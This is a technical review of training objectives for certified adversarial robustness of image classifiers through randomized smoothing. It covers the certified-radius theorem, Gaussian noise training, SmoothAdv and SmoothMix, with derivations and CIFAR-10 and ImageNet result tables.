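# Training Objectives for Certified Robustness Beyond Gaussian Noise Augmentation

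## The certified radius and the Gaussian training baseline

A classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, is certifiably robust at a given input if there is a mathematical proof that no change to that input below a stated size alters the predicted class. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers discovered in the early 2010s that networks with high accuracy on ordinary test images fail on images that have been deliberately altered very slightly. The size of the change that the proof covers depends heavily on training, particularly on the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. The simplest method is to add random Gaussian noise to the training images and otherwise train as usual. Most later objectives build on this method and are designed to outperform it.

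### Adversarial perturbations, and attacks versus proofs

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an ordinary input x but receives a different label. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, write this as d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the classifier, d is a distance and ε is a small number. The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. An attacker who knows the network's weights can find such images with little computation by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel and adjusting the pixels to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps and moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step takes it too far.

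That region is usually a ball in one of two norms. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 could change one value by the full 255 grey levels, a hundred values by about 25 levels each, or a thousand by about 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels lets every coordinate change by 8 at once. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a proof for one norm gives a much weaker guarantee in the other.

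Adversarial training searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. It works rather well, but testing can show only that particular attacks failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had resisted earlier ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation in a given region, including those that no known attack finds.

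Proving robustness is difficult for large networks. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact methods, which decide whether an adversarial example exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which sometimes decline to certify a safe input, handle larger networks, but none had scaled to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing did, because it does not depend on the network's internal structure.

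### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a second one, the smoothed classifier g. To label x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise corrupts x:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ∼ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level is the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise, and a noise draw is one random vector ε. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defence, with a guarantee borrowed from differential privacy. Li and colleagues improved that guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one.

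Suppose f returns its most frequent class on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g keeps the same label at every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. R is the certified radius. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), nearly everyone uses the one-sided form

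R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive as soon as p_A exceeds one half.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Shift the input by δ. For g to keep its label, f must still return that label on more than half of the noise around x + δ. All anyone knows about f is that its region for this class catches a share p_A of the noise around x. So imagine an opponent who may draw the region in any shape, provided that it catches this share, and who wants it to catch as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. The opponent should fill the region with points that are likely under the first Gaussian and unlikely under the second. The ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp(a δᵀz + b) with a > 0, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. The worst region is therefore a half-space whose flat boundary stands at right angles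 to δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)

The problem is now one-dimensional. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the opponent also places a half-space for the runner-up on the far side. The same shift raises the runner-up's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and setting the two probabilities equal gives the full formula for the radius.

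The half-space also explains why nobody can improve the formula using only p_A and p_B. For any perturbation longer than the certified radius, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer, though that classifier may be very different from the network being certified. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g is constant everywhere, and so robust at any distance, but the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true robustness, so a small one does not show that an attack exists.

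### How the radius grows with p_A

The slope of the radius in p_A is

dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Near one half the bell curve is at its tallest and the slope is modest. As p_A approaches 1, φ goes to zero and the slope has no limit. At σ = 0.5 the figures are:

| p_A | Radius R | Slope dR/dp_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 19 |
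| 0.999 | 1.55 | 149 |

Large certified radii come from images whose noisy copies the base classifier almost always gets right. Raising the share of correctly classified copies from 50% to 90% increases the radius by 0.64. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38, even though hardly anyone would notice such a small change in an accuracy figure.

The formula also multiplies by σ, so more noise would increase the certified radius if p_A stayed fixed. But p_A falls as noise obscures the image, so each noise level gives a different trade-off between accuracy and certified radius.

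### CERTIFY and the cap on the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has become the standard one. It runs as follows:

1. Pass n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x through the base classifier and take the most frequent class as a guess at the answer.
2. Pass N = 100,000 fresh noisy copies through it and count how often that class comes up. N is the certification budget.
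3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A (the Clopper–Pearson bound for a binomial proportion) that fails with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh draws to keep the guess from biasing the estimate. Using 1 − p_A for the runner-up loosens the bound only a little in practice, because the noisy copies that miss the top class tend to fall in a single other class. The resulting certificate holds with 99.9% confidence per image, so it is slightly weaker than the deterministic proofs that other methods give. Certification is also slow, taking 15 seconds for a small image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used.

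Sampling reduces the certified radius. If the base classifier gets 99,900 of the 100,000 copies right, the lower bound is about 0.99865. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 1.50, whereas the true probability of 0.999 would give 1.55. The reduction is largest when the true probability is close to 1. Even when all N copies agree, the best available bound is α^(1/N), which is about 0.99993 for the standard settings, so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100,000)) ≈ 3.8σ for any network. At σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1.

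The ceiling on the certified radius rises slowly with the number of draws N, from about 2.5σ for a thousand draws to 3.2σ for ten thousand and 4.3σ for a million. A fair comparison of two methods uses the same N for both, because a larger N increases the radii of the easiest images without any change in the network.

### Certified accuracy, average radius and the baseline figures

One of two common summaries of performance on a whole test set is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy. Published figures are approximate because each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound for 500 ImageNet images and found that the two curves were nearly identical.

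The second summary is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the certified radii over the test set with every misclassified input counted as zero:

ACR = (1/n) Σᵢ R(xᵢ) · 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Having a single number is convenient, but a minority of images with very large radii can raise the average.

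On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with Gaussian noise and certified all 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy, in per cent, came out like this:

| Noise level | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
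| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from the sampling ceiling. The third row is more informative about training. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A of at least Φ(2), or 0.977, and only 22% of test images reach it, a third of those classified correctly. A radius of 1.5 requires about 0.9987, which 8% reach. For most correct predictions, the base classifier is wrong on a few noisy copies in every hundred, so p_A is too low to reach the range where the radius rises steeply.

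On ImageNet, the best noise level gave 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These figures come from 500 images, so each has a standard error of up to about two percentage points, and small differences between methods on ImageNet may not be real. Radii on the two datasets are also not directly comparable. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier for the larger image can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the radius for the same content.

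### The Gaussian training objective

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful radius requires one that labels noisy copies correctly. A network trained only on clean images generally does not, because high-dimensional Gaussian noise moves almost every copy far from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the length of a noise draw is close to σ√d = 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7, and nearly all draws have a length within about one unit of that. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the image, at a distance more than ten times any radius that the method certifies. Natural images and their noisy versions occupy practically separate parts of the input space, so training on clean images does not ensure accuracy on noisy ones.

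The remedy that Cohen and colleagues took over from Lecuyer and colleagues is to train on the shell. Write F_θ(x) for the vector of class scores that a network with weights θ computes, and s_y for the softmax probability of the correct label y, that is, exp(F_y) divided by the sum of exp(F_c) over all classes. Gaussian training minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ E_ε [ −log s_{yᵢ}(xᵢ + ε) ], with ε ∼ N(0, σ²I),

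which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with noise on the images. In practice the expectation is a fresh noise draw each time an image comes round. The noise level is normally the one that the smoothed classifier will use later. (A denoiser placed in front of the network offers a way to skip noise training altogether.)

Why this loss? Cohen and colleagues offer a short derivation. Let p_y be the probability that the base classifier returns the correct label on noisy copies of an input, which equals p_A whenever the smoothed classifier is right. A sensible goal is to maximise the sum of log p_y over the training set. But p_y is the average of an indicator, 1 when the top score belongs to the right class and 0 otherwise, and an indicator has no useful gradient. Replace it with the softmax probability, which is a smooth stand-in, and the goal becomes Σ log E_ε[s_y(x + ε)]. The logarithm is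 concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

log E_ε[s_y(x + ε)] ≥ E_ε[log s_y(x + ε)],

and the right-hand side, summed over images, is minus the Gaussian training loss. Minimising the loss thus pushes up a lower bound on an approximation of the goal. The cross-entropy is a surrogate objective, a differentiable loss that one minimises in place of a quantity one cannot optimise directly.

Neither step in the derivation is tight. For example, if the softmax probability of the right class is 0.99 on one noise draw and 0.01 on another, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −2.31. The loss therefore puts far more weight on the bad draw than the stated goal would. The derivation makes Gaussian training reasonable but leaves plenty of room for other losses.

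### When noise in training helps and when it costs accuracy

Smoothing reduces accuracy on unaltered images, as the first column of the CIFAR-10 table shows. Two analyses examine how much of this loss comes from the noise in training.

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, replace the network with a voting rule. Every training point votes for its own label at x, with a weight equal to the noise density at its distance from x. While σ is small, each point outweighs the rest at its own location, and the rule can reproduce any labelling of the training set. Once σ passes a threshold that depends on how closely the points are packed, a lone point of one class among neighbours of another loses the vote at its own location, and some labellings become impossible. This theorem is about a weighted vote, and a deep network may not behave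 the same way. The true labelling may also well remain possible, since images of the same class tend to be close together.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On handwritten digits with random labels, a network trained without noise fitted the training set perfectly, and training accuracy fell steadily as noise was added. With true labels, on four datasets, accuracy on clean images dropped as σ rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Networks trained without noise did worse when smoothed, with accuracy collapsing at a lower noise level than for networks trained with noise.

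Training with noise does not always improve the smoothed classifier, as Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. They consider two classes and assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it gets, whether or not noise is added. Whether noise helps then depends on the interference distance, which is roughly how far apart the separate regions of one class lie. If the regions are far apart, training noise shrinks each of them and smoothing shrinks them again, so it is best to train without noise. If they are close together, noise can help.

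A one-dimensional example shows how training with noise can help the smoothed classifier. Two intervals of class 1 have a narrow gap of class 0 between them and class 0 on either side. Smoothing the exact classifier with wide enough noise turns the whole stretch into class 0, which is wrong on both intervals. A base classifier trained with noise treats the intervals and the gap as one block of class 1. That block is wide enough to stay class 1 after smoothing, so the only errors left are in the gap.

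Real images seem to be of the second kind. Pal and Sulam trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels and smoothed each at several others. Some training noise always lowered the error, but the best training level often differed from the smoothing level. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy instead. They fixed smoothing at σ = 0.5, varied the training noise, and got lower certified accuracy whenever the two differed, with too little training noise doing more harm than too much. Pal and Sulam's errors are counted on unaltered images, where p_y only has to exceed one half, whereas certificates need p_y to be high. Matching the two noise levels is a sound default for certification, and I would treat the theory only as a reason to try nearby values.

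### Where the baseline leaves room

Cohen and colleagues suspected that one could improve on Gaussian training, perhaps by maximising certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Their loss is most sensitive to p_y when p_y is low, whereas the certified radius is most sensitive when p_y is high. Gaussian training approximately maximises log p_y, whose slope is 1/p_y, or 10 at p_y = 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 0.99. The radius is zero for an image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, and at σ = 0.5 its slope rises from 1.25 at p_y = 0.5 to 19 at 0.99. The baseline therefore gives more weight to images that are still wrong than to those whose radius would grow fastest as p_y increases. That is good for accuracy at r = 0 but poor for certified accuracy at the larger radii in the right-hand columns of the table.

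The other weakness is that random noise draws rarely produce errors to learn from. For an image with p_A = 0.99, the base classifier errs on only one draw in a hundred, and at 0.999 on only one in a thousand. With one draw per pass over the training set, an image may never produce an error during training, even though the frequency of these errors determines whether its certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16 or 1.55. Draws that the network already labels correctly still contribute to the loss, but less as its confidence grows. Random noise also seldom goes far in any particular direction. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a draw has a length of nearly 28, but its component along any fixed direction is typically about 0.5. If the nearest errors lie in a particular direction, a gradient-based search can find them in a few steps, while random sampling would take thousands of draws.

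## Training around adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use gradients to look for a nearby image on which the smoothed classifier does worse, then train on noisy copies of that image instead of the original. They call the search SmoothAdv, and later papers also use the name for the training method. CERTIFY runs on the trained network exactly as before, so any gain in certified accuracy comes from a better base classifier.

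### The search objective

The smoothed classifier counts votes, and this count has no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore attack a soft version that averages probabilities instead. Let s_y(x) again be the softmax probability of the correct label, and let z be noise drawn from N(0, σ²I). The soft version gives the correct class the probability E_z[s_y(x + z)].

The soft version of the smoothed classifier averages the network's probabilities over noisy copies of an input, while the voting version counts the class predicted for each copy, so their outputs can differ. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the average is 0.6, but the class wins every vote. In the experiments, though, points that fooled the soft version were also good adversarial examples for the voting version.

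With ε now standing for the largest distance the search may cover, SmoothAdv looks for

x̂ = argmax −log E_z[ s_y(x′ + z) ], over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

Cohen and colleagues had already tried a very similar objective with the logarithm inside the average, E_z[−log s_y(x′ + z)], but their attacks were not effective. To see what goes wrong, suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. The average probability is 0.5, so SmoothAdv's loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Cohen and colleagues' objective instead averages the two cross-entropy losses, which gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20.

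The slopes of the loss matter more than its values because the search follows the slopes. SmoothAdv's loss has a slope of −1/(0.9 + 0.1) = −1 in each of the two probabilities, so both draws count equally. The averaged loss has a slope of −1/(2 × 0.9) = −0.56 for the easy draw and −1/(2 × 0.1) = −5 for the hard one, so it weights the hard draw nine times as heavily as the easy one.

A search on the averaged loss therefore focuses on a draw that is already misclassified. Pushing the hard draw from 0.1 down to 0.01 adds 1.15 to the averaged loss but lowers the average probability by only 0.045. Pushing the easy draw from 0.9 down to 0.5 adds only 0.29 to the averaged loss but lowers the average probability by 0.2. SmoothAdv's loss rises more for the change that lowers the average probability more, reaching 0.79 after the first change and 1.20 after the second.

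The averaged loss is an upper bound on SmoothAdv's loss, by the same inequality that justifies Gaussian training. Minimizing the averaged loss during training therefore limits SmoothAdv's loss too, but an attack that maximizes the averaged loss does not necessarily make SmoothAdv's loss high.

### From the search to a training step

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so Salman and colleagues replace it with an average over m noise draws. One training step for an image x with label y goes like this:

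1. Take m noise draws z₁, …, z_m.
2. Starting from x, take T gradient steps that increase −log( (1/m) Σᵢ s_y(x′ + zᵢ) ), each of length 2ε/T, and project back to within ε of x after each step. The end point is x̂.
3. Add the same m draws to x̂ and update the weights to reduce the ordinary cross-entropy, (1/m) Σᵢ −log s_y(x̂ + zᵢ).

The weight update in step 3 is plain Gaussian training with the noise centred on the adversarial example, and it uses the averaged loss. The order of the logarithm and the average matters only in the search for that example.

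On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried values of the limit ε from 0.25 to 2, T from 2 to 10 and m from 1 to 8. They raised ε from zero to its full value over the first ten epochs. They used both PGD and decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which searches for the closest adversarial example instead of the worst one within ε.

All attack steps use the same noise draws, which Salman and colleagues say helps stabilise the attack. With fresh draws, each step would follow the gradient of a slightly different function. Reuse also means that the weight update uses the same noisy copies that the attack has just made harder to classify.

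With m = 1 there is nothing to average, so the two positions of the logarithm give the same loss. All the ImageNet models and many of the CIFAR-10 models use m = 1, so their gains must come from searching with noise on the image rather than from the better objective. On CIFAR-10, larger values of m tended to give higher certified accuracy. The number of draws mattered more when Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to test trained networks. With one draw, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger up to 128 draws and hardly improved after that.

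### Why the unbiased gradient estimate is weak

The gradient in step 2 is slightly biased, since the logarithm of a sample average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true mean. An unbiased alternative exists. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, gives

∇ E_z[ s_y(x + z) ] = E_z[ (z/σ²) · s_y(x + z) ],

so one can estimate the gradient by weighting each noise draw by the probability that the network returns. This estimate needs no gradient of the network, which saves time and memory, and it works on votes as well as on probabilities. As an attack it was quite weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect that its variance is too high.

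Estimating the smoothed classifier's gradient by averaging z/σ², weighted by the network's probability for the correct class, takes many noise draws z. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, z has a length of nearly 28, so z/σ² has a length of about 111. If the probability is near 0.9, each term of the average has a length of about 100, but the true gradient can be no longer than 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.8. Averaging 128 draws reduces the random part to a length of about 9, still more than ten times the largest possible gradient. Reducing it to 0.8 would take about 15,000 draws.

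### How the training points differ from Gaussian draws

A SmoothAdv training point is x + (x̂ − x) + z, a Gaussian draw around the image x, shifted by at most ε. The shift barely changes the point's distance from the image. For ε = 1 and σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the distance rises from 27.71 to about 27.73, well within the thin shell where unshifted draws lie. But the shift substantially changes the component along its own direction. In unshifted draws, this component averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift raises the average to 1, or two standard deviations, and only about 2% of unshifted draws have a component that large.

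The shift is small but can produce many more errors. By the half-space argument behind the certified radius, moving an image by ε lowers p_A at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ε/σ). At σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, a p_A of 0.99 can fall to 0.91, which raises the errors from 1 to 9 per hundred noise draws. A p_A of 0.999 can fall to 0.982, which raises them from 1 to 18 per thousand. These are worst cases, and a short search on a real network will usually lower p_A by less. Still, the extra errors come from images with high p_A, on which Gaussian training produces few errors.

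Salman and colleagues found that SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy across the range of radii than two simpler recipes based on ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier. One recipe runs PGD on the clean image and trains on the result, while the other adds Gaussian noise to that result before training. The comparison used the same noise levels and values of ε, with two search steps and m = 1.

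The geometry may explain this. Without noise, every training point lies within a distance of 2 from a clean image, while CERTIFY queries the network at points nearly 28 away. Adding noise afterwards moves the training points to about the distance CERTIFY uses, but a change that fools the network on the clean image may not change many of its votes on noisy copies.

Later methods search over the noise vector and leave the image where it is.

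### Certified accuracy with SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues kept the architectures that Cohen and colleagues had used. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a separate choice of model at each radius:

| Radius | Gaussian (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with pre-training | SmoothAdv with unlabelled images | SmoothAdv with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
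| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 38 | 40 | 37 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

The gains are large, but the comparison somewhat favors SmoothAdv. Its column reports the best of more than 150 trained networks, chosen on the test set, while the Gaussian column reports the best of four. The Gaussian figures are also too low at the largest radii. In the detailed results, Gaussian training at σ = 1 reaches 10% at radius 2.0 and 8% at 2.25, so SmoothAdv roughly doubles the figure at 2.25 rather than quadrupling it.

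Results for single models are more informative. Here are the models with σ = 0.5, T = 10 and m = 1, next to Gaussian training at the same noise level:

| Training at σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.5 | 63 | 45 | 31 | 19 | 13 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 24 | 18 |
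| SmoothAdv, ε = 2 | 49 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 23 |

(Salman and colleagues list these runs under DDN in one table and under PGD in another. PGD seems more likely, because the results depend so much on ε.)

Raising the limit ε lowers accuracy on unaltered images but increases it at large radii. At ε = 2 the network loses 16 points at r = 0 and gains 17 at r = 1.5. Using more noise draws makes this tradeoff less severe. With m = 8 and ε = 1, accuracy is 64% at r = 0, 49% at 0.5, 34% at 1.0 and 22% at 1.5, so the network gains 8 to 13 points at the three positive radii and loses one point at zero. Training was not always stable. In at least three of the CIFAR-10 runs, the network ended up with the same 9 or 10% accuracy at every radius it could certify, which is what a classifier would score if it gave every image the same label.

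On ImageNet the best models compare as follows, again in per cent:

| Training | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 17 |

These results come from 500 images and a choice among 24 models. The standard error is about two points, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gain of 7 to 11 points at every radius.

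On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues' models is higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' models keep under the SmoothAdv attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so Salman and colleagues' models are more robust and the improvement is not just due to a tighter certificate.

The certificates also carry over to the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 2 grey levels moves it an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.435. The study's best model at that radius certifies 68.2% of test images, up from a previous best of 63.8%. Methods built specifically for the ℓ∞ norm had reached 50.0% with interval bounds and 53.9% with a single network trained on a convex relaxation, though their certificates are deterministic.

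### Extra data and the cost of training

Salman and colleagues pre-trained with SmoothAdv on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They then replaced the last layer and trained all the weights for another 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. For the runs with unlabelled data, they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Either addition raises certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 and by 4 or 5 points at 0.5. At radius 1.0 and above, the difference is at most 2 points, and using both together adds almost nothing. The extra data seem mainly to help the network recognise more images and do little to bring p_A very close to 1.

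SmoothAdv's main drawback is the amount of computation that training takes. Each of the T search steps passes m noisy copies of the input forwards and backwards through the network, and so does the weight update, so SmoothAdv needs (T + 1)m passes for every pass in Gaussian training with one noise draw. That is 3 passes with T = 2 and m = 1, and 88 with T = 10 and m = 8. On ImageNet, training on four graphics cards took up to six days instead of two, even with only one or two search steps. Training on CIFAR-10 took between a few hours and a few days on one card.

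### SmoothMix and the problem with a fixed limit

SmoothAdv searches for adversarial examples within the same distance ε of every image. If the network already certifies an image well beyond ε, the search cannot reach a point where the prediction changes. The same ε may be too large for an ambiguous image, allowing the search to reach points where the label no longer makes sense.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) prove in *SmoothMix* that treating images individually by giving each its own noise level fails in high dimensions. If two neighbouring inputs have different noise levels, the guaranteed probability of keeping the class when moving from one to the other is at most C/d, where d is the number of coordinates and C is a constant. In high dimensions the two kinds of noise fill thin shells of different radius that hardly overlap, so we can infer almost nothing about the network's behaviour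 on one from its behaviour on the other. *SmoothMix* keeps σ fixed and changes the training instead. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) also changes the training, using prediction confidence to control robustness image by image.

SmoothMix starts from the observation that a smoothed classifier can be more confident in wrong answers on adversarial images than in right answers on unaltered ones, even though some of the adversarial images no longer show anything recognisable. Jeong and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, ran PGD within balls of increasing radius around the test images, and measured the average share of votes. On unaltered images, the correct class gets 66.4%. On adversarial images at radius 2, it gets 24.3% and the strongest wrong class gets 59.5%. At radius 5, the strongest wrong class gets 82.0%.

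This over-confidence matters because certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the certified radii at x and at a misclassified point x̃ can sum to at most the distance between them. At σ = 0.5, a misclassified point with p_A = 0.999 has a radius of 1.55, so at distance 2 it leaves at most 0.45 for x. A misclassified point with the average confidence at that distance, 59.5%, has a radius of only 0.12 and leaves up to 1.88, about the most CERTIFY can return. The argument therefore applies to misclassified points that are both close to x and classified with near certainty, and the averages do not show how common those are.

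### The SmoothMix loss

SmoothMix searches for an adversarial image much as SmoothAdv does, with the same m-draw estimate of the loss, but without projecting back into a ball. Every step has a fixed length α and follows the normalised gradient, for T steps:

x̃⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x̃⁽ᵗ⁾ + α ∇J(x̃⁽ᵗ⁾) / ‖∇J(x̃⁽ᵗ⁾)‖₂, with J(x) = −log( (1/m) Σᵢ s_y(x + zᵢ) ).

The perturbation still has an implicit limit of αT, the furthest that T steps of length α can go. Jeong and colleagues set αT to 8σ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is 4 at σ = 0.5. By comparison, SmoothAdv's largest ε on CIFAR-10 was 2.

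The next step interpolates between the clean image and the end of the search. With C classes, and with ŝ(x) for the vector of softmax probabilities averaged over the noise draws, the mixed image and its label are

x_mix = (1 − λ) x + λ x̃⁽ᵀ⁾,

y_mix = (1 − λ) ŝ(x) + λ (1/C, …, 1/C),

where λ is a random number between 0 and ½. The label slides from the network's own prediction towards complete uncertainty. For example, if ŝ(x) gives the correct one of ten classes 0.9, its target is 0.70 at λ = 0.25 and 0.50 at λ = 0.5. Jeong and colleagues stop halfway because the end of the search sometimes still shows the original class, and a uniform label there would be wrong. The halfway point is at most 4σ from the image, just beyond the largest radius that CERTIFY can return with 100,000 draws, about 3.8σ.

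The full loss adds a cross-entropy term for the mixed image to Gaussian training:

L = (1/m) Σᵢ [ CE( s(x + zᵢ), y ) + η · CE( s(x_mix + zᵢ), y_mix ) ].

Here s is the vector of softmax probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and η sets the weight of the new term. Half of the training points are ordinary Gaussian draws around the image with the true label. The other half are centred somewhere between the image and the middle of the search path and have soft labels. SmoothAdv, by contrast, gives every shifted point the full original label.

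The optional one-step adversary replaces x in both terms with x̃⁽¹⁾, the first point of the search. This has much the same effect as adding one-step SmoothAdv, and it requires no extra computation because the search has already computed that point.

### How SmoothMix compares with SmoothAdv

Jeong and colleagues report these average certified radii on the full CIFAR-10 test set:

| Noise level | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | SmoothMix | SmoothMix with one-step adversary |
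|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.684 | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.542 | 0.660 | 0.725 | 0.773 |

SmoothMix's advantage over SmoothAdv is at large radii. At σ = 0.5, the two have nearly the same accuracy at r = 0 (65.0% for SmoothMix and 65.3% for SmoothAdv), but at r = 1.5 SmoothMix certifies 23.5% and SmoothAdv 19.5%. With the one-step adversary, SmoothMix certifies 25.7% at r = 1.5, but its accuracy at r = 0 drops to 61.8%.

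This comparison includes SmoothAdv only with ε = 1, which favors SmoothMix. One of Salman and colleagues' own models, with σ = 0.5, ε = 2, T = 2 and m = 8, certifies 38% at radius 1.0 and 28% at 1.5, compared with 37.2% and 25.7% for SmoothMix with the one-step adversary. The SmoothAdv model has the lower accuracy at r = 0, 57%, and its certified accuracies imply an average radius of roughly 0.72. A better choice of ε would therefore close more than half of the gap between SmoothAdv's 0.684 and SmoothMix's 0.737. However, SmoothMix needs much less computation. With the CIFAR-10 settings of T = 4 and m = 2, it takes about 12 forward and backward passes per image in each training step, while SmoothAdv with T = 10 and m = 8 takes 88.

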